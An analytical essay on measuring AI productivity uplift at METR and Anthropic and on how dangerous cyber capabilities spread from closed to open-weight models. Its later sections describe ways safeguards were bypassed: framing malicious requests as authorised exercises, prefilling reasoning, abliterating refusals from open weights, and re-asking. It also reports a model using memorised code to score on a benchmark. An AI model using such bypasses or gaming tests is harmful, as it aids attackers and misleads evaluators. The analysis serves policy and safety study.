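The largest gaps come from what METR calls Cadillac tasks, which people do only because AI has made them quick. Cunningham or Whitfill (they don't say which) started building personal apps once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one in a single attempt. Work that would have taken him months now took minutes, but he had never thought the apps worth much effort, so the gain in value was modest. In another METR example, someone spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long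 without AI. That person's uplift on new tasks is 3.9 ($0.9 + 0.1 \times 30$), even if AI helps with nothing else.

The same three measures can compare a new model with an old one. Suppose a same-day test uses the tasks people now bring to the new model. It then measures uplift on new tasks, which tends to overstate the gain in value. It also leaves out workflow improvements, which tends to understate the new model's effect. There is no reason to expect these two errors to cancel.

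### What 349 technical workers reported

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, how much AI had changed the value of their work. The median estimate was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and the median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5 times. Respondents gave a higher median, 3 times, for how much faster AI let them do their tasks.

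If the survey answers are taken at face value, AI's uplift in value grew by a factor of 1.54 in a year, but we can't tell from the survey how much of that growth came from better models and how much from better habits. Respondents had used coding agents for only seven months on average, so they were learning to work with agents while the models were improving.

METR also gives several reasons to doubt the size of these estimates. When it asked about the value of current work in three ways, the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2, although two of the questions should have produced nearly the same answer. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and they may have unusual views on AI. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong such estimates had been before.

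METR examined the seven people who claimed a tenfold gain or more on at least two questions. It could see public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Only one of the seven seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, and METR suspects that even this person's gain was more in quantity than in value.

The strongest reason for doubt is METR's trial from early 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

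If people misjudged their speed by the same factor in 2026, those who reported working twice as fast would really have been working about 1.3 times as fast. This is a rough guess, because the tools have improved and people have had more practice judging them.

### When developers won't work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time when they could use AI, and that 47 new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals extend to a 9% slowdown.

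METR considers even these figures unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction. The time records were also less reliable, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running.

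METR thinks its estimates are too low because the missing tasks were probably the ones on which AI helps most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found some support for this. The speedup was 6% overall but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. It may be larger still on tasks they refused to submit, but reanalyzing the submitted tasks can't show that.

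Uplift is hard to compare from one year to the next, even in a trial with perfect compliance, because the control group changes too. Suppose a task takes 8 hours with AI every year and 10 hours without it in the first year, an uplift of 1.25. If developers get out of practice and need 11 hours without AI by the second year, the uplift rises to 1.38, although AI has become no more useful. If new tests and documents instead cut the time without AI to 9 hours, the uplift falls to 1.13.

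The experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed describe related problems. People in a control group may secretly use AI, which is much easier to get than an experimental drug. A company may update a model during a study without telling anyone. Participants also get better at using AI, so a trial at launch may poorly predict what people will achieve with the same model a year later. This last problem is the most serious for measuring a model's full effect, because it remains even when researchers fix the model's weights and keep the groups apart.

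Researchers can avoid the refusals by letting everyone use AI and varying only the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

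This is the closest available to a clean comparison of a new model with an old one, but it covers only one task, whose result a program can measure. Because it is a same-day comparison, its starting point includes any habits and methods that help with both models. The 1.8 corresponds to the 1.22 in the invented example, not the 1.47.

### Anthropic's fourfold gain

The most disputed figure comes from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic published with the model in April 2026. Anthropic said it had asked technical staff how much more productive the model made them than working without AI, and the geometric mean of their answers was about 4 times. Anthropic took the figure seriously and said it matched its own experience, but published little about how it had asked the question.

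*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, argues that the fourfold figure is very unlikely to be true on one natural reading. That reading is that Anthropic would do equally well if its technical staff had no AI but did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times faster. Redwood Research calls this serial labour acceleration and guessed, with low confidence, that the true figure was about 1.55. It thought well-informed Anthropic employees would give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4.

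Part of the disagreement may come from the question. An employee who imagines doing last week's work by hand is estimating uplift on new tasks, which include all the Cadillac tasks. In METR's survey, the median for speed was 1.5 times the median for value. Dividing Anthropic's 4 by the same ratio gives about 2.7, still well above 1.55. Overestimation of the kind METR found in 2025 could account for the rest, but it is impossible to tell without the survey's wording.

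A company's output also doesn't rise in proportion to how much faster its staff work. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that code review became a bottleneck after the firms adopted AI agents. According to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*, the amount of code rose by 30%, with no statistically significant increase in completed software. At an AI laboratory, computing power is another limit, since researchers need it to test their ideas.

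Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of its progress through staff productivity would take about ten times the uplift it had observed, or about 40 times. Redwood Research thinks that far less would be enough. It assumes that about a third of AI progress comes from larger training runs and the rest from research. If staff work $L$ times faster and experiments get no extra compute, progress speeds up by

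$$\tfrac{2}{3}L^{a}+\tfrac{1}{3}$$

where $a$ measures how much research depends on labour. Redwood Research's best guess for $a$ is 0.55, but it also finds 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible.

| Labour exponent $a$ | Progress at 1.55 times staff speed | Progress at 4 times staff speed | Staff speed needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 21 times |
| 0.55 | 1.2 times | 1.8 times | 5.3 times |
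| 0.7 | 1.2 times | 2.1 times | 3.7 times |

The dispute over the survey matters because Anthropic could already be close to doubling its pace of progress if staff really worked four times faster, but a gain of 1.55 times would leave it far from that under any of these assumptions. Anthropic's figure of 40 would require $a$ to be about 0.25, just outside the range that Redwood Research finds plausible.

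### What eight times more code is worth

Researchers can also try to estimate uplift from what staff produce. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR, writing for himself, asked what that implies about research. He assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding before AI, that AI helped with nothing else, and that research output is

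$$Y = q_{\text{code}}^{\,0.5}\; q_{\text{other}}^{\,0.5}$$

Eight times as much code then means $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.8$ times as much research per person. The result hardly depends on how easily code can replace other work, measured by the elasticity of substitution $\sigma$:

| $\sigma$ | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Research uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
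| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

If extra code is of little use without more of the other work, researchers will spend less time coding. To still write eight times as much code, they must have become extremely fast at it, which frees many hours for other work. If code can easily replace other work, they will code nearly all day, and a smaller speedup would explain the increase. The two effects nearly cancel at a factor of eight.

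The estimate is much more sensitive to the quality of the code. Kwa gets a research uplift of 2.3 to 2.7 times if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If this factor is 1.83 at Anthropic, the real increase in code is 4.4 times and the research uplift falls to between 1.8 and 2.1 times. Some of the new code is barely useful, such as tools for drawing diagrams of a project. Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5 times.

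His colleague Nate Rush thinks he puts too much weight on a single metric. If the code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Rush argues, the real increase might be closer to 2.5 times. Kwa's simplest formula would then give an uplift of about 1.6, nearly the same as Redwood Research's guess for Mythos Preview. I find Rush's assumptions about as believable as Kwa's, so the code figures are consistent with an uplift of roughly 1.6 to 2.8, not counting any help with other work.

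Kwa's quarterly figures also show how easily one model can get too much credit. Code per person was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026, which he associates with Mythos Preview. But Anthropic's staff got that model only on 24 February, with 40% of the quarter left. If output had stayed at 2.5 times the old level until then, it would have had to average about 10.8 times for the rest of the quarter to reach 5.8 overall. It averaged only 8 times in the next quarter. Unless staff had earlier versions of Mythos Preview, much of the increase probably came from older models and changes in how people used them.

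### The test for a twofold acceleration

Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace of AI progress as a warning sign if AI itself causes the doubling. The cause matters because the company wants to detect a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development. Hiring more people or buying more chips could double the pace without such a loop.

Anthropic looks for an acceleration using its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes many private benchmarks. Considering only models that set a new high score, Anthropic fits one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, then divides the later slope by the earlier slope. For Mythos Preview, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the second line began.

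The range is that wide partly because one exceptional model can bend the line. Suppose a company releases a model every quarter, and each gains 3 points until one gains 9. If later models return to gaining 3, the average slope since the jump compares with the old slope like this:

| Quarters since the break | One jump, then the old pace | Lasting doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
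| 4 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 1.25 | 2.0 |

At first, a single jump looks more dramatic than a lasting doubling. Telling them apart takes several more models, and by then any feedback loop has been running for months. Anthropic also says that few benchmarks are hard enough to place Mythos Preview precisely, and that a different selection of benchmarks could change its score.

The test works best for ruling an acceleration out. If progress hasn't sped up at all, AI probably isn't speeding it up, though a slowdown elsewhere could hide AI's contribution. The test can't identify the cause of an acceleration from the slope alone. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic concluded that the jump to Mythos Preview came from human research, but it did not publish the details. It also checked early claims that the model had made major research contributions by itself, and found that the contributions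 were smaller than they first seemed or that the model had carried out a person's plan.

Another limitation of the test is that a new model's score reflects work done with the help of older models. Anthropic therefore argued that even if AI had caused a jump, it would have been Mythos Preview's predecessors and not the model it was assessing. Redwood Research replies that this should increase the concern, since a stronger model would presumably accelerate the work even more. Both points seem right. The slope can't measure the newest model's contribution, but evidence that weaker models had already contributed a lot would be a reason to expect more from the newest one.

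In June, Anthropic judged Mythos 5's ability to automate AI research to be on the expected trend, and METR's tests supported that judgment. But by November, after an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, METR had estimated that the company's scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

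METR could include several models that Anthropic had not released. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump at Mythos could explain the results from the public models alone, but not the results once the unreleased models are added.

Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. That goes a little beyond the published numbers. If AI caused between half and all of the increase from 1 to 1.9, the acceleration due to AI is between 1.45 and 1.9. The confidence interval includes values above 2, but also values clearly below it. Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible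 interpretations.

With Redwood Research's preferred exponent, an acceleration of 1.45 to 1.9 corresponds to staff working about 2.6 to 4.7 times faster. Yet users of Anthropic's best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The 12-fold figure may be higher partly because the acceleration is averaged over a year in which the models kept improving. But the polls were informal, and people had again changed what they worked on, so the doubling between the two polls is poor evidence that the newest model made anyone twice as productive as Mythos 5 did.

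## What does the delay mean for dangerous capabilities?

The time a dangerous ability takes to spread is also the time everyone else has to prepare for it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why this delay should exist and what ends it. Events in cyber security in 2026 fit the paper's prediction that the leading developers would encounter a danger first. But in its basic model, abilities spread gradually to people with smaller and smaller budgets, whereas in 2026 one became available to everybody within a day.

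### The access effect and the performance effect

In the model, a developer spends $i$ dollars on training. The function $f_h$ (hardware) turns dollars into operations, and $f_a$ (algorithms) turns operations into performance $p$:

$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

As chips and algorithms improve, a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. They also describe a performance effect, in which a given budget buys more performance, so the richest developers reach levels that nobody has reached before.

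The paper doesn't estimate the delay between leader and follower, but a simple version of its argument does. If the cost of reaching a fixed level falls by a factor of $g$ each year, and the follower has $1/R$ of the leader's budget, the follower gets there after

$$T = \frac{\ln R}{\ln g} \text{ years}$$

The rates below span the estimates of catch-up progress given earlier:

| Yearly fall in cost | Delay with a tenth of the leader's budget | Delay with a ten-thousandth |
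|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 8.4 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 4 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 2.2 years |

Pilz and colleagues want governments to use this "critical period" to learn what the leaders have found and to build defences. The leaders can help, because they should have a stronger model to defend with by the time a follower has the dangerous one. This works less well if performance hits a ceiling, since the followers then catch up. It may not work at all where attack is much easier than defence. For example, even a very good protein model might fail to find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one.

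Leading developers may not always be the first to reach a dangerous capability, because a small specialised model could be dangerous before any large one is. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about a thousandth of the training compute of GPT-3.

### Three assumptions, three years later

The basic model assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from better methods, and that developers can use only models they trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax all three assumptions later in the paper.

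Budgets have grown, but in 2025 Anthropic still spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu. For a gap that large, the delay in the table is as short as seven months only at the fastest rate. The best open-weight models trail the frontier by roughly four to eight months, so something besides cheaper training is probably helping them.

Distillation may be one way capabilities spread to rival developers. Pilz and colleagues noted that leading developers had stopped publishing their methods, and expected those methods to spread through leaks, independent discovery and staff changing jobs. They treated API access as something the developer controls. But a rival that distills a model by training on its API outputs can get some of the benefit of a secret method without learning the method itself.

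The third assumption fails most completely. In the basic model, an individual with a ten-thousandth of the leader's budget waits years for the same capability. But if a company publishes a model's weights, the individual can use the model that day and pays only to run it. So the time available to prepare depends less on how fast training costs fall than on when a developer with the capability first decides to publish its model's weights.

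The period also starts late if nobody notices the danger. Pilz and colleagues warn that developers may miss an ability in testing and discover it only once the public has the model.

### Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-6 Astra and GLM-5.3

Anthropic published *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* on 7 April 2026 and gave only vetted defenders access to the model, through a programme called Project Glasswing. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's testers worried most about its ability to both turn software flaws into the building blocks of an attack and combine those blocks into a complete attack.

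OpenAI announced on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber risk, and began a limited release two days later. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that organisations must register with OpenAI or Anthropic to use the models that are best at attacking software.

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August through its own services. It held back the weights for safety testing with security partners and published them on 25 August, three days before its deadline, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far and put it about four months behind the American frontier.

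In each of several tests, the same tester ran both GLM-5.3 and an Anthropic model. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports Anthropic's results, and Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's. An exploit is a program that uses a flaw to attack a system.

| Test | Tester | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, complete exploits | Anthropic | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
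| ExploitBench, overall score | Z.ai | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| CyberGym (finding and confirming flaws) | Z.ai | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| Timed exploit writing, six-hour budget | Z.ai | 130 tasks | Mythos 5: 247 tasks |

The first row is the best basis for measuring the delay. Its two results differ by 1.5 percentage points, and the standard error of that difference would be about 2.3 points even if all the attempts were independent, so the test can't distinguish the two models. GLM-5.3's weights were published 140 days, or 4.6 months, after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The delay is six months if counted from when Anthropic's own staff got Mythos Preview.

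The other rows come from Z.ai's tests of its own product, and nobody had verified them when Reuters reported them. But Z.ai's ExploitBench score for the older GLM-5.2, 24.4%, is almost the same as the 24% that UK AISI and CAISI measured, which makes the rest more believable. If the figures are right, Mythos 5 was already well ahead by the time GLM-5.3 caught up with April's model at writing exploits.

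The security company Irregular also tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks in simulated networks. The model completed 3 of the 13 at least once, compared with 9 of 10 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*. The tests weren't identical, so the results can't be converted into a delay in months.

Irregular found a reason to distrust some high scores. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), GLM-5.3 used code it remembered from training in about 80% of the successful runs examined in a separate test of finding flaws planted in open-source code. Closed models do this too, but a model trained later is more likely to have seen the code behind a public test, which could make the delay look shorter than it is. Memory can't explain all of GLM-5.3's success,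 because Anthropic's researchers also used it to find previously unknown browser flaws and combine them into a working exploit. That took less than an hour of a person's attention and about a day of the model's work.

### What holding back Mythos Preview achieved

Keeping Mythos Preview private didn't stop another closed model from soon showing the same ability. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out the same month and was the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete one of AISI's full attack simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

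Withholding a model should at least make it harder to distil. The Decoder suggested, plausibly, that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 did so poorly at writing exploits.

This protection seems weak in cyber security, judging by GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai credits all the improvement to more reinforcement learning and synthetic training environments, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. A program can check whether an exploit works, so a developer can reward success without a teacher model. We can't tell from one case how much sooner Z.ai would have reached this level if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone.

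The programme gave some defenders a head start. Its members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software during those months. Companies outside the programme benefited only from the fixes that reached them in time.

Finding flaws is also much quicker than dealing with them. Z.ai and Chinese security teams used Z.ai's systems to find 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, according to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. Only 53 were public when GLM-5.3 launched, and most of the others were under embargo while the company notified the projects. The 11 days between GLM-5.3's launch and the release of its weights is very little time for that kind of work.

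### Why safeguards don't travel with the ability

A closed model's protection comes partly from training that teaches it to refuse some requests, and partly from software that monitors and blocks users. A student model distilled from it doesn't inherit that software, and it learns to refuse only if its training examples include refusals. A developer who wants working code will ask for code and discard any answer that isn't code, including refusals. The student can then have the teacher's skill but be much less likely to refuse dangerous requests.

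A developer can separately train a model to refuse harmful requests, as Z.ai evidently did with GLM-5.3. In Anthropic's tests, the model refused direct malicious requests. But it complied 64% of the time when the researchers described the same request as an authorised security exercise, and 92% of the time when they wrote the beginning of its reasoning for it.

With open weights, users can also remove the refusals permanently. The usual technique, abliteration, compares the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, finds the pattern that leads to a refusal, and edits the weights to suppress it. Anthropic's abliterated copy complied with the malicious request every time. On two of three sets of harmful requests, its refusal rate fell from over 90% to 3% or less, while its general scientific ability stayed about the same. Several developers had published their own altered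 versions within days of the release.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells a competing product and says its safeguarded Claude models resisted these techniques, but other testers found something similar. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's 13 attacks. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks in tests by UK AISI and CAISI. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got it to comply by asking again.

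Safeguards also vary between open-weight models. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 potentially more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) than other Chinese open-weight models, though it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models in the comparison. CAISI adds that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can circumvent its safeguards, even if it resists jailbreaks.

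These tests use finished models, so they can't show how much of the missing caution was lost in distillation and how much the developer never tried to teach.

### When a danger assessment goes out of date

An assessment can go out of date within weeks. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026. Thirty-seven days later, Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, which uses the same base model but scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench. The improvement took further training, but anyone who had downloaded GLM-5.2 could have attempted the same with enough money and skill.

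Better software can have a similar effect without any training. Anthropic (2025) describes Incalmo, a toolkit built with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, which translates a model's attack plans into the exact commands needed. With it, ordinary language models fully took over five of ten test networks and parts of four more. They did far worse without it, and an assessor who had tested them a month earlier, before they had the toolkit, would have called them harmless in this respect.

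Long attacks, like other long tasks, are especially sensitive to small improvements. If a new harness raised a model's reliability at each step from 90% to 95%, its chance of completing a 32-step attack without a mistake would rise from 3% to 19%. Its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts would rise from 29% to 88%.

A reassessment would start from the exact weights tested at release. The assessors would repeat the original tests in the original harness to check that nothing else had changed, then run them in the best harness available, with more attempts and a larger token budget. For an open-weight model, they would also test copies with the refusals removed and copies given extra training. They would need some new tasks each time, because published ones end up in training data. Reassessments make sense at fixed intervals and whenever a much better harness appears.

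The result is more useful for a closed model, whose developer can tighten access or withdraw it. Nobody can recall published weights, so for an open model a bad result is useful only as a warning to defenders. The assessment before an open release therefore has to leave a margin for whatever people later build around the model. AISI says its tests probably underestimate open-weight models slightly, because it didn't try to get the best possible performance out of them.

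### Should anyone slow the spread?

Wide and early access has benefits, and AISI lists many of them. An organisation can run an open-weight model privately, adapt it to its own work and rely on it not to change or disappear. Some safety research needs access to the weights.

These models are also cheap. A long attack simulation cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At the developers' own prices, it would cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A small firm could afford to test its network every week at that last price. Low prices matter if attackers will soon have frontier models, as CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* predicts. The paper recommends that every organisation fix its vulnerabilities and then install AI-based defences, which is difficult without access to a capable model.

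Restricted access also gives a few companies a lot of power. They decide who counts as a legitimate defender, and they may learn about weaknesses in everyone else's software first. Pilz and colleagues point out that a leader can have a temporary monopoly on a new ability, and may be able to use the early profits to stay dominant after it loses its technical lead.

The tests may also exaggerate the danger. The simulated network that Kimi K3 took over in one of ten attempts had a deliberate way in, no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that the model can attack small, weakly defended systems if someone gives it initial access.

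The main argument for delay is that publishing a model's weights can't be undone, while a delay can be ended at any time. In cyber security, waiting is worthwhile only if people use the time to repair software. A good compromise would give a broad group of defenders early access and base the length of the delay on how quickly the repairs are made. The group would have to include smaller organisations and independent researchers, or the delay would mostly protect those who are already well protected.

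Biology is a harder case because nobody can patch the human body. Pilz and colleagues suggest controlling what an attacker would need besides the model, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. They also discuss an agreement among leading developers to stop work on an ability that is too dangerous. That could work while only a few companies are close to developing the ability, but the access effect would keep increasing the number of companies that had to agree.
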